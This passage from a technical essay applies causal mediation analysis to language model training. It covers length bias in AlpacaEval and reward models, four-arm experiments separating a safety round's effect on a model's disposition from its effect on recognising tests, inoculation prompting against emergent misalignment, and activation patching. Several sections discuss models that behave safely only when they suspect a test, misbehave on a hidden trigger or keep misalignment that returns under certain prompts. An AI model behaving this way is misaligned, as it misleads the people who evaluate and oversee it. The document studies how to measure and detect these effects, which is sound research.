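| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward for length alone thus matched the learned reward models almost exactly, but this doesn't show that answers won the comparisons on length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48%, so training on length must have changed something else too. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and may have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

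The 2.0% figure is also shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length buckets, which is a failure of positivity. With a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, which kept answers shorter, the share not due to length was 15.1%.

### How AlpacaEval controls for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each one, and a version of GPT-4 judges which answer is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their method has three steps.

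1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for model m over baseline b on instruction x:

   P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

The θ terms represent the two models' general strength. ΔL is the difference in response length, s is its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let it affect the two models differently. The second step sets ΔL to zero, which removes the middle term, and the third averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

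Suppose that on some instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φₘ is 1, and the model's answer is longer by 1.1 standard deviations. The length term is then 0.8, the total is 0.4, and the predicted chance of winning is 60%. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and describe the result as the model's direct effect. They draw on methods for the controlled direct effect, in which an analyst fixes the mediator, and here they fix the length difference at zero. The difference would also be zero on every instruction under A=0, where the baseline's own answer takes the place of the model's. The controlled and natural direct effects of replacing the baseline with the model are therefore the same.

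When developers compare the length-controlled win rates of two checkpoints, the difference is a controlled effect, because both checkpoints are set to the baseline's length. It is a natural effect only if the old checkpoint already wrote answers of that length.

The correction changed many models' rankings. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The benchmark also became harder to game by changing the length of answers. Prompting the baseline model to be concise or verbose produced win rates from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

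Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This is some evidence that length had distorted the GPT-4 judge's ranking more than people's. It is weak evidence that the causal estimate is right, because Arena voters see answers at their actual length, so their votes include any effect of length.

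### What else disappears when length is fixed

Response length is partly a result of which model answers, so adjusting for it removes part of the model's effect, some of which may be worth keeping. Evaluators often call length a confounder, as Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) does for its own leaderboard, but a confounder would have to affect which model answers.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects preferences mainly through the amount of information in an answer. When they pasted together three copies of GPT-4's answer, which added length but no information, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. If longer answers contain more facts, comparing answers at equal length excludes the benefit of those extra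 facts.

They also prompted GPT-4 to give concise answers, detailed answers, or answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People compared each kind with GPT-4's ordinary answers and then with reference answers of similar length.

| Win rate | Concise | Detailed | Detailed, relevant and logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ordinary reference | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 judge, uncorrected | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
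| GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, length-matched reference | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable, because the corrected figures are further from people's judgments than the uncorrected ones. That is a fair objection to using it to predict people's preferences. As an estimate of the direct effect, though, it is better compared with the judgments of people who saw length-matched answers, and the errors then shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The largest error is on the answers designed to be best, whose scores the correction lowers too much. The two methods needn't agree exactly, because the matched references have the tested answer's length while the regression uses the baseline's.

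Length matching can fail to hold length constant when comparing a model before and after training. Hu and colleagues tested models before and after direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. With length-matched references, the gain in win rate from this training was 3.2 points instead of 4.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 7.0 instead of 8.3 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But the references were matched to each model's own answers, which were longer after training, so the smaller gains don't compare the two checkpoints at the same length and aren't controlled direct effects of the training.

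Developers might want to discount padding but keep the length that useful content requires. They would then block only the arrow A → Z and leave M → Z open. This effect is identified under the usual assumptions if they can measure content, because it blocks only an arrow leaving A. The average behaviour it requires is

Σ E[Y | A=1, m, z] P(z | A=0, m) P(m | A=1),

which gives each answer the new model's content and the length at which the old model would have expressed it. Length-controlled AlpacaEval does not measure content, so it can't provide this.

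### When content affects both length and preference

Useful content can also bias the length coefficient. Suppose length has no effect on the judge's choices. The baseline never explains its answers, while a new model does so on half of the instructions. The new model wins 80% of the time with an explanation and 50% without one, or 65% overall. Its answers with an explanation are long 80% of the time and otherwise match the baseline's length, while those without one are long 20% of the time.

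Since length has no effect, the win rate at equal length should still be 65%. But only a fifth of the equal-length answers contain an explanation, so they win 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% of the time. A regression with unconstrained coefficients also gives 56%, which removes more than half of the 15-point improvement.

The explanation is an exposure-induced confounder, because training adds it and it affects both length and preference. Adding it to the regression as another feature and setting that feature to the baseline's value would give a win rate of 50%, because this also removes the explanation's own effect. The correct calculation weights the equal-length win rates with and without an explanation by how often the new model gives each kind of answer: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

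In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe nearly the same case as a limitation of their adjustment. A step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and their regression does not account for this.

The bias can also inflate a model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The actual win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%, because quality had determined which answers stayed long. They then added a mild penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model terms before length. The penalty lowered the figure to 12.2% with almost no effect on ordinary models, but it doesn't remove the confounding.

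A more direct check is to change the length of an answer and see how its reward changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute, such as length, and leave everything else alone. Rewriting also tends to fix typos, so they rewrote each answer back and compared the two rewrites. To test the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals, or an original with one rewrite, made the first letter appear to affect reward, while comparing two rewrites gave an effect near zero.

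The method gave much smaller estimates of length's effect on leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in these models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. Their method assumes that accidental changes are the same whether a rewrite lengthens or shortens an answer. This is doubtful, since lengthening may add detail and shortening may remove it. But if reward models score detailed answers higher, this would exaggerate the effect of length, so it can't easily explain the small estimates. These results are for reward models, though, not AlpacaEval's judge.

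A more flexible curve doesn't solve the problem either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line, which corrects errors of shape but not confounding. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested an earlier calibration method that also fits a curve. When all AlpacaEval answers were pooled, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this correlation was larger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer answers. A correction fitted across prompts can therefore look successful while leaving or creating a bias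 within them.

### When the result is a controlled direct effect

The length-controlled win rate represents a controlled direct effect if nothing unmeasured affects both the length of an answer and its chance of winning, if the regression has the right form for every kind of instruction, and if the model writes enough answers of about the baseline's length. For a comparison with the baseline, it then also represents the path-specific effect along all routes that avoid length. If unmeasured content affects length, the length-controlled win rate represents neither effect. In the example with explanations, it is 56%, while the win rate is 65% with length fixed and 50% with the explanations also blocked.

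Chatbot Arena's practice shows how hard it is to meet the condition on form. In August 2024, Li and colleagues added length and counts of headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind its rankings. Of these, length had by far the largest influence. With this style control, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects on answers that use web search, and in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to its leaderboard for those answers.

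In May 2026 Arena added a term to correct for a bias towards the answer shown on the left. This correction is easier to justify than the one for length. A model's training doesn't determine where its answer appears on the screen, so removing the effect of position doesn't remove the effect of anything the model did.

Even a valid controlled direct effect includes every side effect other than length, so it doesn't measure quality. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a penalty on length, using four random seeds for each setting. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the confidence the model expressed from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused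 the change. If a judge rewards confident answers, holding length constant leaves that reward in the direct effect.

Training can also avoid most of the length increase. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning on preferences doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward according to length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. An increase in average length can't explain that gain, although answers may still have become longer on some prompts and shorter on others. The result also doesn't show how much of the standard method's gain came from length, because the rescaled reward is a different training change.

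## Splitting the training change into parts

Developers can find out how a training change worked by altering it. If they can build one version of the safety round that strengthens only the disposition and another that improves only test recognition, they can train a model on each and compare the results. Effects defined by splitting a cause into parts that someone could in principle apply separately are called separable effects.

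Robins and Richardson proposed the idea in 2010, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* develops it with an example about smoking. The cause A is smoking, the mediator M is high blood pressure, and the outcome Y is a heart attack. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. The nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers could test a predicted heart attack rate by running a trial of such cigarettes, without having to set each smoker's blood pressure to the value it would have had without smoking.

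This approach requires the parts of the cause to be well defined. It doesn't require that anyone can set the mediator M, or even that "the outcome when M is 0.7" has a single meaning, which is doubtful when M is a disposition.

Suppose developers' safety training uses contrived scenarios in which a model could hide a mistake, each paired with an honest response. These examples may teach the model that hiding mistakes is harmful, and also what a test looks like. A part aimed at the model's disposition, A_M, might place the same choices inside ordinary work that doesn't look like a test. A part aimed at recognising tests, A_Z, might keep the contrived scenarios but remove the option to hide a mistake.

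### A four-arm training experiment

An experiment with four arms, or groups of training runs, covers every combination of the two parts. The table uses the worked example with binary variables and assumes a clean split, in which A_M directly affects only the disposition and A_Z directly affects only recognition.

| Arm | Prompts recognised as tests | Misaligned rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 20% | 28.7% |
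| M part only | 20% | 25.3% |
| Z part only | 80% | 12.8% |
| Both parts | 80% | 11.2% |

The misaligned rates are plain averages of test results. To compare them, the developers need to assign training runs to the arms at random and have enough runs in each. They don't have to measure the disposition or recognition, or assume cross-world independence.

| Contrast | Drop, in points | What it estimates if the split is clean |
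|---|---|---|
| Neither part, then M part | 3.4 | A → M → Y, with the old level of recognition |
| Z part, then both | 1.6 | A → M → Y, with the new level of recognition |
| Neither part, then Z part | 15.9 | Both routes through Z, without the M part |
| M part, then both | 14.1 | Both routes through Z, with the M part in place |

Applied separately, the two parts lower the misaligned rate by 3.4 and 15.9 points, a total of 19.3. Applied together, they lower it by only 17.5. The 1.8-point difference is the interaction between the parts, which arises because the disposition has less effect on a model that already avoids an action after recognising a test.

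The interaction matters most when an arm is missing. Developers who train only the Z part and credit the rest of the total effect to the disposition would report 1.6 points for it. If they train only the M part, they would report 3.4. Developers with all four arms often average the two contrasts for each part, which here gives 2.5 points for the disposition. Averaging reduces noise because it uses every run, but adding the M part doesn't have a 2.5-point effect on either the old model or one with the Z part. Because the interaction is small and its estimate combines the noise of four arms, detecting it takes about seven times as many runs per arm as detecting the 3.4-point effect.

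Training can also create an interaction between the two parts, because both change the same weights. A model that has learned to recognise the scenarios as tests may use that recognition to produce the rewarded responses. The M part would then strengthen the disposition less in the combined arm than it does alone.

The combined arm should also behave like a model that went through the original safety round. If it doesn't, the original round had an effect that neither part reproduces, such as a general reluctance to act. The developers can check this by training a fifth arm on the original round.

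### Which part may affect what

Developers who have only the old and new models can sometimes predict the two missing arms. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* proves that, if the graph has no hidden variables and every combination of values can occur, this is possible exactly when no variable responds directly to both parts. For the M-part arm, the identification formula given earlier again gives 25.3%, but this figure is now a prediction about a training experiment that someone could run.

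Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*, call the requirements for such a prediction dismissible component conditions. Adapted to the developers' graph, there are three:

- The M part does not change test recognition.
- At any given level of recognition, the Z part does not change the disposition.
- At any given levels of recognition and disposition, the M part does not change behaviour.

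Any direct effect on behaviour then belongs to the Z part, unless the developers separate it out as a third part. With four arms and measurements of Z and M, they can test all three conditions. A failed test doesn't prove that the split is bad, since a hidden common cause of the disposition and behaviour, or of recognition and the disposition, can produce the same result.

Suppose the M part raises recognition from 20% to 40%, because even the realistic examples are somewhat artificial. The misaligned rate in that arm would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 6.5% = 20.6%, and the M part would appear to lower the rate by 8.1 points instead of 3.4. The 8.1 points are still the true effect of training on those examples, but they are no longer the effect along A → M → Y. If the developers can measure recognition, they can reweight the results to the original 20% recognition level and recover the 25.3% misaligned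 rate, under the same assumptions as before.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when another event, such as death, can prevent the outcome they are studying. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) introduced separable effects for such cases. For example, intensive blood-pressure treatment might seem to increase kidney injuries partly because it keeps alive patients who would otherwise have died before their kidneys failed. The 2020 paper describes a hypothetical split of the treatment into a component that binds to receptors in the kidneys and a remainder that lowers blood pressure. The separation would be complete only if the remainder affected the kidneys solely by keeping patients alive. This condition probably doesn't hold, because low blood pressure can itself injure the kidneys.

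Stensrud and colleagues call the weaker situation partial isolation. If the kidney component affects neither blood pressure nor survival except through the kidneys, its effect avoids the route through death, although the rest of the treatment also causes some of the kidney harm that doesn't run through death. Partial isolation is enough to answer the practical question of what would happen if patients received the treatment without the kidney component. The developers can ask the same about a safety round without the part that teaches test recognition.

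A recanting witness limits what any such experiment can measure. Measuring the whole natural effect through M requires both the old and the new level of recognition on the same prompt. A trained model has only one level on each prompt, so no combination of training parts can produce both. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* shows that, for every two-way split of the cause it considers, no arm matches the required counterfactual. Adding a third part for the direct arrow and training all eight combinations would not help. Lai and colleagues, who extended separable effects to several mediators, count three interventions when each acts on one variable and four when each acts on one route. Two of those four act on Z, and their routes start with the same arrow.

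Splitting the cause can nonetheless reveal errors that experiments on the mediator miss. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a hypothetical trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, in which participants have access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial can buy the drug but can't use the clinic. Those who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and more likely to accept the clinic's treatment inside it. Because of this link, the usual formula for the natural direct effect gives the wrong answer, but randomly assigning both trial participation and the drug would not reveal the error. Opening the clinic to people outside the trial would give the right answer. Similarly, by training the M part alone, the developers could find an error that they would miss if they only set the disposition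 directly.

### Training runs that approximate an arm

Singhal and colleagues' experiments on response length roughly cover three of the four arms. The starting model had neither part, standard preference training had both, and training on length alone approximates the Z part, though it seems to have changed more than length. On the WebGPT questions, training on length alone produced 6 of the 8 points by which standard training raised the win rate above 50%. The experiments lack a model trained on content with length held constant. If that model's win rate were 52%, the gains from the two parts would add up to the full 8 points, but if it were 57%, either part alone would produce most of the gain.

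The developers could build separate arms most easily if different training examples taught the two lessons, because they could then leave out the examples that teach one of them. But a single contrived scenario may teach both, and the developers would then need a way to make the model learn only one. Several recent methods attempt this.

Inoculation prompting is the simplest of these methods. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when testing the model. In one experiment they took school mathematics problems, rewrote the answers in Spanish and capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Ordinary fine-tuning taught both habits, which also appeared on unrelated prompts. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English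 but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

These runs and the model before fine-tuning make up a complete four-arm design, though with two separate outcomes instead of one that both traits affect. The blocking was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. A replication on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem.

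Inoculation also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd aesthetic preferences. In all three cases, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced broad misalignment (Z), but the models still learned the narrow habit (M). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a reduction from about 20% to 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. If inoculation blocked only the broad channel, those 17 points would be the effect of adding the Z part of the training change when the M part is already present, not the effect of the Z part alone.

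### Why inoculation works, and what it leaves behind

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal account. Let π₀(y | C) be the probability that the untrained model gives answer y in context C, and let q(y) be the probability that the training signal favours. C₀ is the neutral context, and C_s is the context with the inoculation prompt. The change that training still has to make under the prompt is

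log[q(y)/π₀(y | C_s)] = log[q(y)/π₀(y | C₀)] − log[π₀(y | C_s)/π₀(y | C₀)].

Suppose training would normally make an unwanted answer ten times as likely, and the prompt alone makes it eight times as likely. Training under the prompt then only has to make the answer another 1.25 times as likely. Because the prompt already produces most of the unwanted behaviour, the weights need to change less.

Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. When models were trained on insecure code, prompts that described the bad behaviour reduced misalignment, but a placebo prompt with very similar wording did not. In the other experiment, they taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after the model had learned them, but not before.

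The subtraction applies to everything the prompt makes more likely, so the prompt's wording determines what is blocked. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt was much less effective against this behaviour than a prompt describing the evil behaviour as occurring only when there was an unusual token. Developers who misdescribe a side effect may therefore hardly block it.

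A prompt can also block too much. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, tested training that favoured playful, brief answers. When the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as usual and almost no brevity. But in some variants the prompt drew out more of a trait than the training signal favoured, and training then pushed the trait below its starting level. A path-specific effect requires the side-effect channel to stay at its old value, so a model with less of the side effect than before cannot serve as the M-part arm.

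A more serious difficulty is that the unwanted trait may still be there. Tan and colleagues found that a test prompt as mild as "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training, could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions of this kind can hide misalignment, so that it appears only in contexts that trigger it. It also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, so inoculation can greatly reduce misalignment on ordinary prompts even if certain contexts still trigger some.

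Replacing the English instruction with an invented word does not prevent new prompts from raising misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a word in its training prompts to mark a quarantined context, and all three new prompts it tested on the resulting model raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or swapping the word for English synonyms often did so too, though the effect varied widely in strength between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring a behaviour back most strongly tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

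An evaluator can look for a hidden trait by testing models from each training condition under each test condition. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this with three models and four harmful datasets. It trains each model with and without the inoculation prompt, then tests it both without a system prompt and with the training prompt restored. If the inoculated model misbehaves only when the prompt is restored, the training has made the side effect conditional on the prompt without removing it. The inoculated model can then fairly stand in for the M-part arm only on prompts that do not resemble the inoculation prompt.

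The wanted trait can also become conditional on the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that training under any fixed prompt can tie whatever the model learns to that prompt. This would explain why inoculating GPT-4.1 against writing in Spanish also weakened its tendency to write in capitals. It would also make a method look more selective than it is if the evaluator measured only the unwanted trait. Riché and Warncke could not give a general figure for the effect's size, which seems to depend strongly on the set-up. Varying the prompt's wording sometimes restored the wanted traits, but often let the unwanted ones return too. Tan and colleagues' placebo result suggests that a fixed prompt alone doesn't explain the reduction in misalignment from insecure code, though it can't rule out a similar problem elsewhere.

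This could have the opposite effect to the one the developers intend. They might add "This is a test" to every example in the safety round so that the model does not learn to spot tests itself. If the disposition then becomes tied to that statement, the model will behave well when it suspects a test and less well otherwise. Its test scores would be excellent, so the developers would have to test it on prompts it does not take for tests to detect the problem.

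### Steering and ablation during fine-tuning

Other methods act on the model's internal state during training instead of on its prompt. Chen and colleagues (2025) use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits. A program can extract such a direction from a written description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Adding the vector during fine-tuning supplies the trait from outside, so the model does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Once the trainers remove the vector, the trait should not remain.

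Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) does the reverse. It deletes chosen directions from the model's internal state during fine-tuning, so the model can't use the concepts they represent to fit the data, and stops deleting them afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. It also reports that each model needs its own sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into separate features, and that a person has to interpret those features. Nobody had yet tested the method on a wider range of models.

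Neither method is guaranteed to block all of the named channel and nothing else. A model may represent test recognition along several directions and learn through one that the developers left alone. The direction they add or delete may also carry useful information, such as how artificial a situation is, which a model might need to judge whether an action would do real harm. Ablation also holds the concept at zero during training instead of at its old value, so the disposition develops in a model that cannot notice tests. Once the ablation is removed, the disposition may respond to the concept differently than it would have after the ordinary training round.

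Even perfect blocking would not necessarily produce the M-part arm. Removing nicotine from a cigarette does not add tar, but a training process that can no longer lower its error through test recognition may strengthen the disposition more. In the worked example, suppose recognition stays at 20% and training continues until the disposition operates on every prompt. The misaligned rate would fall to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. That drop of 11.7 points would be an effect of the blocked training, but the disposition contributed only 3.4 points in the original round. To measure that contribution, the developers would have to check that the disposition is no stronger in the blocked model than in the original one at each level of recognition.

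This compensation is welcome if the aim is a better model. A safety round that can't rely on test recognition might produce a disposition that works in more situations, and developers may prefer it even though it gives a poor estimate of how the original round worked.

### Fine-tuning on documents about evaluations

*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach and colleagues, 2026) provides the best approximation so far to the Z part of a safety round. According to Heidari and colleagues' survey of related work, fine-tuning on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations made models score safer on safety benchmarks, although the models never stated that they were being tested.

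This result corresponds to comparing the arm with neither part and the arm with only the Z part in the four-arm experiment. It is evidence that knowledge of evaluations can by itself make a model appear safer, so the route through Z can matter in practice. It can't show how much of an ordinary safety round's effect goes through Z, because such a round may teach much less about evaluations, or teach it differently. It also doesn't separate A → Z → Y from A → Z → M → Y.

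The parts may also overlap. A document that explains how evaluators score answers probably also explains which answers they consider harmful, so a model could learn from it what harm is. Some of the improvement would then come through the disposition and might carry over to ordinary use. Two more arms could help separate these explanations. One would be trained on documents that describe the format of evaluations but not their standards, and the other on documents that discuss the same standards without mentioning evaluations.

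Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests may not reveal whether training the M part alone changed recognition. Deckenbach and colleagues' models would have passed this check because they did not state any awareness of being tested.

### Path-specific effects as a training objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a path-specific effect to train an agent, rather than to measure what it has learned. It deals with parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The training calculation sets such a part to the value it would have had under a default action, so the agent gets no credit for effects that pass through it. In a toy example, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10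 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for 1 point, but uses the short path if the person has already fallen in by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some. The method removes the agent's incentive to cause a side effect, but the side effect can still occur. The method also needs a way to compute the default value. Experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulation and further assumptions.

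## Setting the mediator inside the model

Training extra models to separate the routes is slow and expensive. Developers who have both checkpoints can also intervene while the models run, by reading a model's internal state and overwriting parts of it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that this avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe one unit under two different interventions, because the same language model can be run under both. Developers can therefore carry out some nested counterfactuals that medical researchers can only infer.

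### A recipe for the intended route

Suppose the developers know where each model represents test recognition, Z, and the disposition, M, and that Z comes first in the computation. The effect along A → M → Y is E[Y(0, Z(0), M(1, Z(0))) − Y(0)]. Three runs of each prompt are enough to compute it:

1. Run the old model. Record its test recognition, Z(0), and its behaviour, Y(0).
2. Run the new model with Z(0) written over its own test recognition. Record the disposition that results, M(1, Z(0)).
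3. Run the old model with that disposition written over its own. Read the behaviour and subtract Y(0).

The last run keeps the old model's own test recognition in place, so the outcome is exactly the nested counterfactual in the formula. This recipe follows from the definitions, but none of the published experiments described below carries out all three steps on two checkpoints.

Ordinary activation patching overwrites part of a model's internal state in one run with the value recorded in another. Here it would copy M from the unmodified new model into the old one. That gives Y(0, M(1)), in which the disposition still reflects the new model's test recognition. With the constant arrow strengths from the first section, suppose that on some prompt the old model has Z = 0.2 and M = 0.3. The new model has Z = 0.7 and M = 0.9, because training raises M by 0.4 directly and by another 0.2 through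 recognition. Ordinary patching writes 0.9 into the old model and lowers the misaligned rate by 6 points, while the recipe leaves out the 0.2 from recognition, so it writes 0.7 and lowers the rate by 4 points.

The other 2 points came along A → Z → M → Y, so the effect along that route is the difference between two patched runs. The recanting witness is also not a problem when M comes before Z, because the developers can write the new disposition into the old model while freezing test recognition at its old value, which leaves only the intended route.

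Patching prompt by prompt also removes the need to assume cross-world independence and to adjust for features of the prompt, but it requires three assumptions about the network. The part the developers overwrite must contain all of the variable and nothing else. Both models must encode the variable in the same way, and the rest of the network must process the altered state as it would one that arose without intervention.

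Long answers complicate this method because a model generates each token from the text so far, so the developers have to repeat the three runs at every token. Once the patched disposition changes a word, both models are continuing a text that neither would have written alone. That text may lead the old model to recognise a test it had missed before, and the result then includes the effect of this later recognition.

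### From patching prompts to patching checkpoints

Vig and colleagues used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2, treating a change in the prompt as the cause. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by running the original sentence with that neuron set to its value from the altered sentence. Much of the effect ran through relatively few components.

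Patching a component affects everything that later uses its output. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study indirect object identification, the task of picking the right one of two names to complete a sentence, in GPT-2 small. To isolate the connection between two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), the researchers changed the earlier head and froze the other heads at their original values. They saved the later head's resulting value, then reran the model with only that value inserted. This is the same method of computing a mediator under one set of conditions and inserting it under another.

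Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths and showed that it computes a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each path, so a researcher can treat the occurrences as separate inputs:

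f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Changing only x₃ changes the prompt on the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths unchanged. Each path gets its own copy of any variable it shares with other paths, and the copies can hold different values, so a recanting witness is not a problem inside a network.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that a plausible set of paths can leave out much of an effect. They tested the standard account of how a small two-layer model repeats a phrase it has already seen. On their measure, the paths in that account explained 28.2% of what two key heads contributed. Adding paths that carry the same words through other heads raised this to 48.6%.

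In both studies the model stayed the same and the prompt changed. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead patched between two models that had read the same prompt. The models had to remember which of seven boxes held an object. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%. A group of attention heads, which the researchers call value fetchers, retrieves the name of the object. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs in Llama-7B with those from a fine-tuned model, Llama-7B performed as well as the fine-tuned model.

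Some of the gain credited to the value fetchers probably came from other heads, the position transmitters, which supply the position in the text that the fetchers read from. Patching the transmitters alone also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning worked by improving the fetchers themselves. The transmitters are upstream of the fetchers, just as test recognition is upstream of the disposition. To isolate the fetchers' own improvement, one would run the fine-tuned model with Llama-7B's transmitter outputs written in, record the fetchers' outputs, and patch those into Llama-7B.

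### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied patching between checkpoints to safety training. They taught three models with about seven billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them on preferences for harmless answers. They ranked neurons by how much the safety training changed their activity. At each token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the values of the top-ranked neurons into the model from before safety training, and let that model choose the next token.

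Chen and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 neurons were enough to restore over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance. That figure appears to compare the final scores directly, with lower scores being safer. A mediation analysis measures how much of the *improvement* was restored, which can also be calculated from the published scores.

| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
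| Share of neurons patched | 5.7% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Score before safety training | −2.4 | −7.6 | −8.2 |
| Same model with patched neurons | −12.0 | −13.3 | −12.6 |
| Score after safety training | −11.8 | −13.5 | −13.6 |
| Share of the improvement restored | 102% | 97% | 81% |

These scores come from the main benchmark, BeaverTails. Across all four benchmarks, the share restored ranges from 67% to 104%, which is still a large effect for so few neurons. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect, so overwriting neurons isn't enough by itself to produce the result. But this control is weak, because most random neurons changed less in training, so copying their values alters less. The neurons identified were nearly the same across five training runs with different random seeds.

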